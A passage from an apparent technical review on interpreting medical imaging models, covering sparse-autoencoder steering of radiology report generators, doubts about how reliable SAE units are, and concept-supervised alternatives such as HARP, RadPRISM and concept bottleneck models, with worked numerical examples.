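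One hundred reports is a small sample for measuring the effect of altering a unit. One unit on the boost list was strongly active in only 43 of 9,951 studies, usually when the model had started repeating a sentence, yet switching it off added 30 false findings across the 100 reports. A single report in which the model kept repeating itself could account for most of them.

Editing units creates a technical problem, because an SAE never rebuilds a hidden state perfectly. If the model continues from the rebuilt version, it inherits the reconstruction error along with the edit. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoid this by decoding both the original code z and the edited code z′, and adding only the difference to the original hidden state:

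δ = Dz′ − Dz

h′ = h + αδ

The earlier example of an effusion with a pacemaker shows why the residual update helps. The SAE rebuilds the embedding (0.5, 0.87) as (0.25, 0.43), so replacing the original with the rebuilt version would halve the evidence for both concepts even without an edit. The residual update leaves an unedited embedding unchanged. When α is 1, switching off the pacemaker unit, which has an activity of 0.5, subtracts 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) and gives (0.75, 0.43). This lowers the pacemaker score to zero and raises the effusion score from 0.5 to 0.75, closer to the correct value of 1.

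The update is also proportional to each unit's activity, so a unit that is inactive on a token has no effect there, whereas the MAIRA-2 experiment pushed every token equally.

The composite score for report quality gives 40 percent of the weight to GREEN. The rest goes to RadGraph, which compares the findings and how they relate, CheXbert, which compares 14 labels, and BERTScore, a general measure of similar wording. On the MIMIC-CXR test set, the published results were:

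| Model | Composite before steering | After steering | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 31.5 | 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 33.3 | 35.7 | 7.2% |
| CheXOne | 25.0 | 29.2 | 17.0% |

The figure for CheXOne looks too high. None of its four component scores rose by more than 11.7 percent, and a weighted average can't rise faster than all of its parts. Applying the stated weights to the published components gives 26.6 before steering and 29.2 after, a gain of about 10 percent. That is still the largest gain of the three, and CheXOne's developers had already tuned the model with reinforcement learning.

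### More findings, true and false

Steering made RadVLM's reports more complete, but it also increased the total number of errors:

| Significant errors in 3,314 reports | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 5,305 | 6,417 |
| Missing findings | 7,888 | 7,234 |
| Wrong locations | 1,040 | 1,208 |
| Wrong severities | 881 | 953 |
| All types, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 |

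The GREEN score still rose, from 27.7 to 28.8, because recovering a missing finding both adds a match and removes an error. Suppose a report matches three findings, misses three and invents two. It has three matches and five errors, so it scores 3/8, or 0.375. If steering recovers one missing finding but adds two invented ones, the report has four matches and six errors. Its score rises to 4/10, or 0.40, even though it contains one more error.

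Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but argue that it reflects fuller reporting with some repeated stock phrases, rather than dangerous fabrication. RadGraph, CheXbert and BERTScore results also improved, which supports their argument. They reason that a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a redundant remark about a normal variant. But some additions were serious. In the IU X-Ray collection, steering recovered a dialysis catheter that the original report had missed, and in another patient it invented a compressed vertebra.

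The balance was better in that collection. With the same units and settings, missing findings fell by 850, false findings rose by 223, and total errors fell by 713. No radiologist judged the steered reports in this study or the MAIRA-2 one, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer them.

### Do different models share the helpful units?

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* takes its title from a comparison of the three models. For each model, the researchers took the top 100 units to boost and the top 100 to suppress at each layer, and calculated what share of each group mainly affected each type of error. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in these profiles between models was 0.65 to 0.75 for boosted units and 0.41 to 0.58 for suppressed ones.

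Harmful units therefore still overlapped, but less. The profiles also don't show what the units represent. Two models would match perfectly if half of the boosted units in each prevented missing findings, even if one model's units concerned fractures and the other's concerned catheters. Some overlap also results from how the researchers filled each list of 100, taking units in turn from the four error types.

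The researchers suggest that boosted units represent habits common to careful radiology writing, such as checking the lungs, heart and bones in order, and that suppressed units represent stock phrases peculiar to one model, such as a string of negatives at the end of a report. The text that most activated several RadVLM units fits this explanation, but the study examined only 12 RadVLM units this way and none from the other models.

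### Control without a single meaning

To pass the test in the MAIRA-2 experiment, a unit had to change one named concept and nothing else. The later study required only that reports improve on average, which a polysemantic unit can achieve. Suppose a unit makes the model more likely to mention both effusions and pacemakers, and is active for ten patients. In six of them it causes a false report of an effusion, and in two it causes a correct mention of a pacemaker. Switching it off removes six false findings and creates two missing ones, so there are four fewer errors. The unit would still fail the MAIRA-2 test, whether it was named for effusions or pacemakers, because it affects both.

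Many units in RadVLM have mixed effects. At layer 16, switching off any one of 80 units, out of 500 candidates, reduced false findings but increased missing ones. Unit 1925 responded most strongly to old rib fractures and a nerve stimulator, but it was active in every study examined. Switching it off increased missing findings by 0.37 per report and reduced wrong locations by 0.08. These effects show that a unit can be useful even when its meaning is unknown, but they don't prove that it is polysemantic, since a unit that simply made reports longer would also reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

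Altering a unit can also help control a model's answers when the unit's role has little to do with disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied why MedGemma sometimes changes a yes-or-no answer when a question is rephrased, for example from "pneumothorax" to "collapsed lung". They found an SAE unit at layer 17 that was linked to how the question was framed. Holding that unit at a fixed value cut the rate of changed answers by a relative 31 percent and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. But in 158 selected cases where the answer had changed, removing the unit's contribution fully reversed only 15 percent of the changes, so most had other causes too.

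Conversely, a signal that is easy to read may offer little control if many dimensions carry it, as they do for findings in PILLAR-0. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in four language models that answered medical questions without images. A simple classifier could predict false answers from a layer's activity with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86, and a few hundred randomly chosen neurons worked nearly as well as the best ones. But steering the neurons most associated with false answers did not reliably prevent them across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

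If a concept is spread over several units, altering them together may make more sense than altering one alone. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer tissue under the microscope, steers toward the average code of the image tiles that most activate a unit, instead of raising only that unit. This could move the whole concept, but the average will also include anything else those tiles have in common.

The same mixing can affect directions that researchers find without an SAE. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the model BiomedGPT from inventing comparisons with earlier scans. They warn that the obvious direction, from reports without comparisons to reports with them, also encodes clinical findings, so subtracting it could turn "pneumonia" into "normal". They used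 a language model to sort the comparisons into classes such as "improved" and "worsened", found a main direction for each class, made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them.

With the averaged direction, a measure of invented comparisons fell from 0.237 to 0.189, and agreement with the radiologist's reports on CheXpert's labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321. The rise in agreement is better evidence than the geometry that the findings were preserved, because class directions that are perpendicular to one another can still have an average that isn't perpendicular to the directions for findings.

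### What a random direction can do

Neither of the two main studies reports steering with random directions or randomly chosen units. This control matters because any strong enough intervention can change a report. If random directions of the same length caused as many off-target changes in MAIRA-2, those changes would be weak evidence that its units mix concepts. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026), which studies clinical language models, reports random controls for every intervention for this reason.

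Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models*, show how misleading the results can be without such controls. They asked three models whether 624 chest X-rays of children showed pneumonia, and steered each model along the average difference between examples with and without pneumonia. On MedGemma, a direction taken from written statements about pneumonia raised F1, here a measure of diagnostic accuracy, from 0.58 to 0.87, but a direction built only from "yes" and "no" phrasing did equally well. MedGemma had been answering "yes" too rarely, and once the researchers chose the best cutoff for each condition separately, it scored 0.89 both without steering and with the pneumonia direction.

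For CheXOne, every steering direction gave results within or near the range of 20 random directions. Only the third model, NV-Reason, improved reliably with adjusted cutoffs, from 0.77 to between 0.86 and 0.87. Part of this gain may have little to do with pneumonia. Before steering, NV-Reason gave "yes" and "no" a very low combined probability as its next word. Steering toward pneumonia raised that probability to 0.05 with the direction from text and 0.25 with the direction from images. Steering along the "yes" and "no" direction also raised the model's score, to 0.80.

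## How reliable is the decomposition itself?

If random directions can steer a model about as well as chosen ones, the units of an SAE may be more arbitrary than their names suggest. SAEs can split one finding across many units, merge findings that occur together, or learn a general unit that fails to activate on some cases it should cover. They also learn different units when training starts from different random weights, and partly random SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones on several standard tests. The evidence for these problems comes from language models, artificial data and ordinary photographs, not from medical models.

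### Splitting, absorption and composition

An SAE splits a concept when it has several narrow units for the concept and no general one. For example, it might have separate units for left, right, small and loculated pleural effusions (loculated means the fluid is trapped in pockets), but none for pleural effusion in general.

The sparsity penalty can keep an SAE from learning a unit for a general concept such as effusion. Suppose a left-sided effusion has the embedding (1, 1) and a right-sided one (1, −1), where the first number represents the effusion and the second its side. An SAE with a general effusion unit and a unit for each side uses two active units per effusion, with a total activity of 2. An SAE with decoder vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) uses only one, with an activity of 1.41. Both SAEs reconstruct the embeddings perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, even though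 none of its units responds to every effusion.

In absorption, the general unit remains but is inactive where a more specific unit is active. Suppose an ordinary effusion is (1, 0) and a loculated one is (1, 1). Representing the loculated effusion with one unit along (0.71, 0.71) again incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using an effusion unit and a loculation unit. The general unit can then have encoder weights of (1, −1), so it equals 1 for an ordinary effusion and 0 for a loculated one. If 20 of 100 patients with effusions have loculated ones, the general unit misses those 20, whose fluid is harder to drain.

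A detection score could easily fail to reflect this gap, as with other descriptions that are too broad. If 2 percent of X-rays show a loculated effusion, a random sample of 30 inactive images would contain fewer than one such image on average.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured both faults in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, using a concept with a known answer, the first letter of a word. To detect splitting, they trained a classifier on the best unit for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and looked for a jump in F1. Adding a second unit raised F1 considerably for "L" but hardly at all for "N", so the SAE had split only the "L" concept. Sparser SAEs split concepts more often, and wider or sparser SAEs had more absorption. In absorption, a unit for words that start with "L" may, for instance,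 fail to activate on "lion" because that word has its own unit.

In composition, one unit merges concepts that occur together, such as pulmonary edema and an enlarged heart. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar confusion in photographs. The four images that most activated the best unit for "sports ball" were all tennis scenes, but one showed no ball. The equivalent in radiology would be a pneumothorax unit that responds to a chest drain even when no lung has collapsed.

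### The same data, different units

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and compared the resulting units. They paired the units of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder vectors. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

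Two SAEs with 32,768 units each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42 percent of their units. SAEs with about 131,000 units, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

The overlap fell when the SAE had more units or more active units per input, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90 percent of their units.

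Some of the unshared units still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its partner in the other SAE was almost unrelated. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that the model represents, so an auditor who finds no unit for chest drains can't rule out that the model represents them.

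Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each unit of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 percent, although they compared only decoder vectors, a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most units reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

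Removing the stable units damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable units were less arbitrary than they seemed, because their decoder vectors occupied much the same region of the embedding space in every SAE. For example, one SAE might have units for left-sided effusions and large effusions, while another has units for large left-sided effusions and small left-sided effusions. The units have different meanings, but either pair can describe the same differences in side and size.

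This defense is less reassuring for rare diseases. Unstable units were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. In text, many unstable units responded to word fragments, which an interpreter can often ignore. In radiology, a rarely active unit could represent a rare tumor. Removing it would hardly affect the average reconstruction error, because few patients have the tumor.

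Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs. They pooled units from several runs, removed duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the units most likely to reappear. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed hidden states almost as well as an ordinary one. However, this selection could discard the unit for the rare tumor.

### Can trained SAEs beat random ones?

A unit that reappears with every seed could still fail to match anything the model represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. Each 100-dimensional embedding was the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of units and the correct average number of active units.

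When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate threshold for each unit) and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although their explained variance was about 0.67. The BatchTopK SAE found three of the 3,200 features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. If recovery had depended on frequency alone, the three weaker SAEs would have found only features present in more than about 3 percent of inputs, and TopK only those present in more than about 0.09 percent.

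These cutoffs would exclude many diseases, but the test was unusually demanding. It had 20 active features in 100 dimensions, while the MedCLIP SAE uses about 16 active units for 512 dimensions. The artificial features also occurred independently, unlike clinical findings.

For real language models, nobody knows the correct features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones. This differs from Wesp and colleagues' control, which randomized the image encoder and trained the SAE normally. In one version, the decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version kept the encoder weights random. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 include:

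| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of the best single unit for a concept | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the units were also nearly as accurate when the decoder stayed near its random starting values, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90 after full training. Even with a random encoder, about 30 percent of units had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

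The trained SAEs still had an advantage in this comparison, since no single random version came close to them on every test. Across several layers, models and SAE types, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better at concept detection and editing in 41 of 60.

Training could have moved the decoder vectors a long way toward real concepts even if they stayed near their random starting values. A vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and 0.6 with a meaningful direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 with that direction.

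The editing score also has a high floor. One test, for example, is whether an edit can change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at these two tasks, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 by failing the first and passing the second. The fixed random decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to no effect. The random encoder's 0.64 is harder to attribute to this floor.

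Another possible defense is that SAEs represent concepts with groups of units rather than single ones. When Korznikov and colleagues tested this using the best five units for each concept, trained SAEs outperformed the best random version by only 3 to 8 percent. They add that researchers usually name and steer units one at a time, so accepting this defense would mean giving up the main use of SAEs. But they describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

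They also looked at SAEs for CLIP, which is closer to a medical encoder. Some trained units in two of the four layers had clearer meanings than units from a random SAE, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They compared the units by eye, without scores, so the comparison gives only a rough impression.

### Tests with labeled and edited photographs

Klotz and colleagues designed tests that trained SAEs pass and random ones fail. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 units on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings of two photograph collections, one labelled with 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other with 80 kinds of object.

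Their first test allows for splitting by matching up to three units to each label. The group counts as active if any of its units is active. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with an effusion have it on the left and 40 on the right, and the SAE has a perfect unit for each side. The left unit alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. Together, the two units have an F1 of 1.

Groups of units consistently matched the labels better than single units did. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units per group, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten. However, a classifier trained on the original embeddings did much better than any SAE, so the units isolated only part of the available information.

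A good match could still arise because two concepts occur together, as tennis and the ball do. For their second test, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object, and kept 5,467 pairs of images. They checked whether the matched units switched on when an attribute appeared and off when it disappeared.

Trained SAEs did clearly better than untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones scored close to zero on the second. These results are better evidence for SAEs than the MonoSemanticity score, which barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones or from random activity. However, Klotz and colleagues averaged that score over all units, which is not its intended use.

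Larger SAEs often did worse on the edited images. For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with labels kept improving up to 2,048 units, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra units correlated with the labels but did not respond reliably to the attributes themselves. Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size, but the best size probably depends on the amount of data. The bird collection is small, and some of the larger SAEs seem to have overfitted it.

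The edits also affected units that should not have changed. On average, units matched to an unchanged label switched on or off in 12 percent of cases for objects and 21 percent for birds. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, and unintended changes by the image generator may explain some of it. But if removing a pacemaker from an X-ray altered the effusion units in one in five cases, a radiologist would have good reason to distrust those units.

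Two failures on bird images have parallels in radiology. Units matched to orange upper parts also responded to orange underparts, much as a unit matched to left-sided effusion might also respond to right-sided effusion. None of the four most activating images for purple underparts, a rare attribute, showed that attribute.

### Scores that disagree

No single score seems enough to judge an SAE. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several scores for 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and photograph collection. The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions.

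They also adapted a description test from language models. A captioning model described each cell of a 4-by-4 grid over an image. Gemma then used the captions and activity levels for five images that strongly activated a unit to propose a concept for the unit, and used that concept to predict the unit's activity in ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged over units.

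All 27 SAEs reconstructed the embeddings well, with an explained variance of 0.89 or more, but their average description scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The SAE with the highest description score had one of the lowest MonoSemanticity scores, 0.001. Overall, the two scores were not correlated, and neither correlated strongly with reconstruction quality.

Some of the low scores probably reflect poor SAEs rather than a problem with SAEs in general. About half of all units were active at once in the standard ReLU SAEs and about a fifth in the TopK SAEs, compared with about 0.2 percent in the MedCLIP SAE. The third type of SAE, which selects units one after another, activated 0.8 percent of its units and had description scores between 0.28 and 0.43.

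The description score is also uncertain. Captions can omit the detail that activates a unit, and the check against human judgment covered only two units. Across 14 images, the model's scores correlated with those of 16 participants at 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### Which overlaps between units matter?

Some researchers judge an SAE by how much its decoder vectors overlap, because overlapping units can interfere with one another. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this depends on how the units are used. They define the effective interference between units i and j as

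Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

where d is a decoder vector, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs in which both units are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activities in those inputs. Three hypothetical pairs show the difference:

| Units | Overlap (dᵢ·dⱼ) | Both active (πᵢⱼ) | Product of activities (Mᵢⱼ) | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbilical catheter and calcium in the aorta | −0.9 | 0 | – | 0 |
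| Effusion and pacemaker | −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | −0.0025 |
| Edema and enlarged heart | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.03 |

The first pair overlaps the most but never interferes, because no patient has both. Positive interference is "constructive" in that the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams caution that constructive interference isn't necessarily beneficial. For example, a chest-drain unit could reinforce a pneumothorax unit.

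They also explain how an SAE's design affects the overlaps. In the simplest design, the encoder and decoder share weights and there are no added constants. Training then pushes units that are active together toward perpendicular directions, but not units that are never active together. Separate encoder weights or added constants let the SAE compensate for an overlap instead of removing it. Experiments on Pythia 160M and images of handwritten digits supported this account.

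A penalty on every overlap would therefore be partly wasted on harmless pairs. But effective interference is a property of pairs of units, so it can't show whether a single unit responds to both effusions and pacemakers.

### Structured SAEs

Some designs try to reduce the polysemanticity that remains within units. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model that represents each image patch separately. An ordinary SAE ignores which patches belong together, and one of its units for a park bench was also active on grass.

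Their method first groups patches into regions, using the patches' positions and the model's attention between them. It then adds two penalties to the training loss. One of them, group sparsity, encourages a unit to cover a whole region. In its general form, this penalty takes the square root of each unit's summed squared activity over the region's patches, then adds the results across units. If one unit has activity 1 on all four patches of a region, the penalty is √4 = 2, whereas if four units each have activity 1 on a different patch, it is 4.

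The exclusive sparsity penalty encourages different regions to use different units by squaring each unit's total activity before adding up the results. One unit that is active at 1 in two regions adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while two units that are each active at 1 in one region add 1² + 1² = 2.

At layer 15, the average overlap between a unit's active patches and the matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594 on a scale from 0 to 1, while explained variance stayed above 0.99. MonoSemanticity scores rose by 2.4 percent on average, but this is weaker evidence because Klotz and colleagues found that the score barely differs between trained and untrained SAEs.

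The method could be harder to apply to chest X-rays because, like a heatmap, it can't separate findings that lie in the same patch. Exclusive sparsity might even split one finding into several units. If the fluid at the bottom of each lung formed its own region, the penalty for a single effusion unit would be twice that for separate left and right units.

### How far do these results apply to medical models?

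Splitting and absorption are likely in medical SAEs, because their cause isn't specific to language. They can lower the sparsity penalty whenever one concept implies another, as "loculated effusion" implies "effusion". But the rates for first letters are weak evidence of how often this happens to clinical findings.

The figures for seeds are also hard to apply to MedCLIP's SAE. It uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which was the more consistent type in Paulo and Belrose's tests, and it has fewer units than the SAEs in their main experiments. It may therefore be more stable than theirs, but measuring by how much would require training a second SAE on the same X-rays. The same check would help with Holland and colleagues' unit I87, which predicted 96 diagnoses but has no clear name.

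Korznikov and colleagues' results are most relevant to how researchers evaluate medical SAEs. Researchers have judged these SAEs by explained variance, descriptions, detection with a few units, and steering, and partly random SAEs nearly passed similar tests. The 21 successful descriptions of MedCLIP units would be more convincing if an SAE with a random encoder or decoder produced far fewer.

The photograph tests are the closest to radiology because they used CLIP, which was trained in much the same way as MedCLIP. Repeating them on X-rays would require pairs of images that differ in only one finding. Such pairs would be difficult to make because one finding can cause another change, as when an effusion compresses the lung beside it. Radiologists would also have to check the pairs. Even with bird images, a second review rejected about 11 percent of a sample of edited pairs that had passed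 the automatic check.

Comparing an SAE with others trained from different seeds and with random SAEs requires no new labels and little computing. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics card, and their Gemma SAEs had nine times as many units as MedCLIP's.

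## Can reports and medical ontologies keep concepts apart?

Researchers can specify clinical concepts before training, rather than train an SAE and then check whether its units match them. Radiology reports name many of the findings in a scan, and medical ontologies record how findings are related, for example that a loculated effusion is a kind of pleural effusion. Training with this information can concentrate a concept in fewer units or give it its own representation, though a representation named for one concept can still respond to another.

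### HARP and the Concept Fragmentation Score

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations*, from the program of the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, studies how one finding spreads over many SAE units. It introduces the Concept Fragmentation Score (CFS), the effective number of units that each clinical concept uses. A standard way to compute an effective number of units is to take the entropy of the units' shares of a concept's activity and raise 2 to that power. The effective number of labels for MedCLIP's dimensions uses the same formula.

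If four units account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the activity for pleural effusion, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the effective number of units is 3.4. It would be 4 if the units had equal shares, and 1 if a single unit accounted for all the activity.

The study's training method, HARP, takes its targets from reports. It expresses each report's findings as terms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which groups different wordings of the same concept. HARP uses the UMLS to shape the units during training, whereas Haque and colleagues used it only to name units afterward. HARP compares the code for a whole examination with the concepts in the report, so researchers don't have to assign concepts to units in advance.

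HARP makes this comparison in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits hierarchies. As Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain, the number of branches in a tree grows exponentially with depth, and so does the volume of hyperbolic space, while flat space runs out of room. In the Poincaré version, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between u and v is

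d(u, v) = arcosh[ 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ]

Suppose "pleural disease" is at the center, effusion at (0.9, 0) and pneumothorax at (0, 0.9). In hyperbolic distance, each finding is 2.9 from the center and 5.2 from the other. The distance between the findings is 88 percent of the distance through the center, compared with 71 percent in flat space. In a tree, the figure would be 100 percent, because the only path between siblings runs through their parent. Hyperbolic distances are therefore closer than flat ones to distances in a tree.

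HARP had a CFS of 22.3 on MIMIC-CXR X-rays held out from training, compared with 76.9 for a baseline that also used the ontology but supervised each unit separately in flat space. Reconstruction did not get worse. Without further training, the same SAE also lowered the CFS on CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI. Simple classifiers trained on its codes did about as well as before on CheXpert and improved on the other two.

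A variant that supervised each unit separately in hyperbolic space collapsed and had a worse CFS. Hyperbolic geometry alone is therefore not enough, and supervising whole examinations probably accounts for much of the improvement. Supervising whole examinations in flat space would show whether the geometry helps at all.

An effective number of 22 is still far from one unit per concept. An auditor checking whether a model had used an effusion would have to look at 22 units or more. Some of this spread may be harmless, since a broad concept such as effusion can have separate units for size and side. Some of the units may also represent other findings in the same patients, if the score counts every unit that is active when an effusion is present.

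A low CFS doesn't rule out polysemanticity either. If one unit responded to both effusions and pacemakers, and no other unit responded to either, both concepts would have a perfect score of 1. A complete audit would also count how many concepts each unit responds to.

Fragmentation can also be reduced without labels. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) studies a related problem in ordinary photographs, where a unit is active on only some of the image patches that show its concept. It attributes this to the standard SAE objective, which treats patches as independent. An SAE that accounts for their spatial arrangement recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data, and its units also matched concepts better on DINOv2 embeddings. The reconstruction lost mainly fine detail, which the paper describes as unimportant for concepts. That is doubtful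 for radiology, where a thin line can be the only visible edge of a collapsed lung.

### One representation for each finding

Supervision can also begin earlier, in the encoder. *RadPRISM* (Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) used 323,562 chest X-rays from 203,602 examinations at a Munich hospital. Two radiologists defined 19 concepts, including pneumothorax, chest drain, pacemaker and fracture, and a language model split each report into short texts by concept. For example, "Right chest drain in place, small right effusion, normal heart" becomes separate texts for the chest drain, effusion and heart.

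RadPRISM starts from an existing X-ray encoder, which stays fixed, and learns 19 queries. Each query gathers information from the image patches into its own list of 540 numbers. Training then applies a separate contrastive loss to each concept and averages them:

L = (1/19) Σₖ Lₖ

The loss for effusion compares the image's effusion list only with texts about effusions, from the same patient's report and from other reports. If a report doesn't mention a concept, its image contributes nothing to that concept's loss. In training, 95 percent of cases had no text on fibrosis and 92 percent had none on emphysema, so the researchers added sentences such as "no emphysema" to some reports where the radiologist had probably seen nothing abnormal.

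For comparison, Drexel and colleagues trained a model with the same encoders and X-rays but one query and whole reports. Without training a classifier for any finding, RadPRISM reached an average AUROC of 0.868 over the 19 concepts, compared with 0.717 for the whole-report model. They attribute the difference to the way they organized the supervision. Part of it may come from the test, which compared images with short prompts about one concept, because RadPRISM had trained on similar short texts and the other model on full reports. On X-rays from Stanford, RadPRISM scored 0.025 lower on average than CARZero, an earlier model that does not use this schema.

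The researchers tested the separate representations in two other ways. First, they checked whether the point in the image that received the most attention for a finding lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. Second, they had RadPRISM retrieve descriptions of a chosen concept, such as the type of a device or the side of an effusion, from earlier reports. Six radiology residents, supervised by two specialists, judged outputs for 200 X-rays. At least one of the top three descriptions was right in 78 percent of cases, averaged over concepts, though only one resident assessed each case.

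These tests show that the representation for a finding contains information about that finding, but not that it excludes everything else. The loss does not penalize the pneumothorax list for also responding to drains, and the results for pneumothorax suggest that it does respond to them. RadPRISM detected pneumothorax in the Stanford X-rays with an AUROC of 0.973, but its point of greatest attention fell inside the outlined area only 10 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for an enlarged heart.

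Drexel and colleagues think the edge of the lung was too fine for the image resolution, so the model probably relied on cues such as chest drains. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 10 percent figure runs from 0 to 30 percent, which suggests very few X-rays, but CARZero had the same problem. If this explanation is right, the model used the shortcut even though chest drains had their own representation. A direct test would be to predict chest drains from the pneumothorax list, using only patients with a pneumothorax.

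The 540 numbers in each list have no preferred axes either, since rotating the image and text lists together leaves the loss unchanged. RadPRISM therefore names whole lists rather than single dimensions, and one dimension in the effusion list may still mix an effusion's size with the side it is on.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model gives every concept a named score and makes its diagnosis from those scores. One network, g, predicts the concepts from the image x, and another, f, predicts the diagnosis from the concepts:

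ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to knee X-rays, first predicting features that radiologists use and then predicting the severity of osteoarthritis from those features. A radiologist who disagrees with a score, such as the one for bone spurs, can correct it and see how the predicted severity changes.

This makes the diagnosis look easy to trace, but the scores can carry information that their names don't mention. This is called leakage. Suppose a model scores only pleural effusion, and has to predict whether a patient has a pneumothorax. Drains would help with that prediction, so training may produce scores like these:

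| The scan shows | True effusion label | Effusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, no drain | 1 | 0.90 |
| Effusion and drain | 1 | 0.99 |
| Drain, no effusion | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.01 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the effusion score is always right, but the values 0.99 and 0.10 occur only when there is a drain, and a flexible second network can learn to recognize them. The score is then polysemantic, and the second network can use information about drains even though no concept is named "drain".

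Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Cᵢ is the true label for a concept, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, Cⱼ another concept and Y the diagnosis, then

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

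If the four kinds of scan in the table are equally common, the true effusion label gives no information about whether there is a drain (0 bits), while the score determines it completely (1 bit). The definition also allows for concepts that occur together. An accurate edema score will give some information about heart size, but this counts as leakage only if the score gives more than the true edema label does.

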